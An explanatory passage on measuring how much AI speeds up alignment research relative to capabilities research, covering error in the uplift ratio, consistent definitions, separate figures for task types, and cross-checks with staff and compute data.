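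Random errors in the two uplifts do not cancel in the ratio. If each uplift could be wrong by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 1.37. The first year's ratio of 0.6 could then be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.82, and the second year's ratio of 0.5 anywhere from 0.36 to 0.69, so the company couldn't be confident that the ratio had fallen at all. The randomised trial of both kinds of team, with about 490 tasks, could detect a difference between them as large as the first year's, but not the change in the ratio from 0.6 to 0.5.

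The definitions are harder to get right than the statistics. The company has to use the same kind of uplift for both teams, because comparing one team's speed with the other's value would be meaningless. It also has to decide how to classify work that serves both alignment and capabilities, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Counting a large coding project of this kind as alignment research could raise the ratio even if nobody's work changed. The ratio also rises if capabilities researchers get less help from AI, so the company should always publish both uplifts.

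Different kinds of alignment work also need separate uplift figures. Suppose the alignment team spends half its time coding, which AI makes four times faster, and half deciding what results mean, which AI doesn't speed up. The uplift for the whole job is 1.6. A company that measured only the coding would report an uplift of 4, the same as the capabilities team's in the second year, and so a ratio of 1 between the two teams' uplifts.

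Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, since none of them tracks automation perfectly. Two of these metrics, staff numbers and the distribution of computing power, would be a useful check on the ratio. If a company reports a ratio near 1 but has been moving people and computing power from alignment to capabilities, the amount of alignment work is still falling behind the amount of capabilities work.
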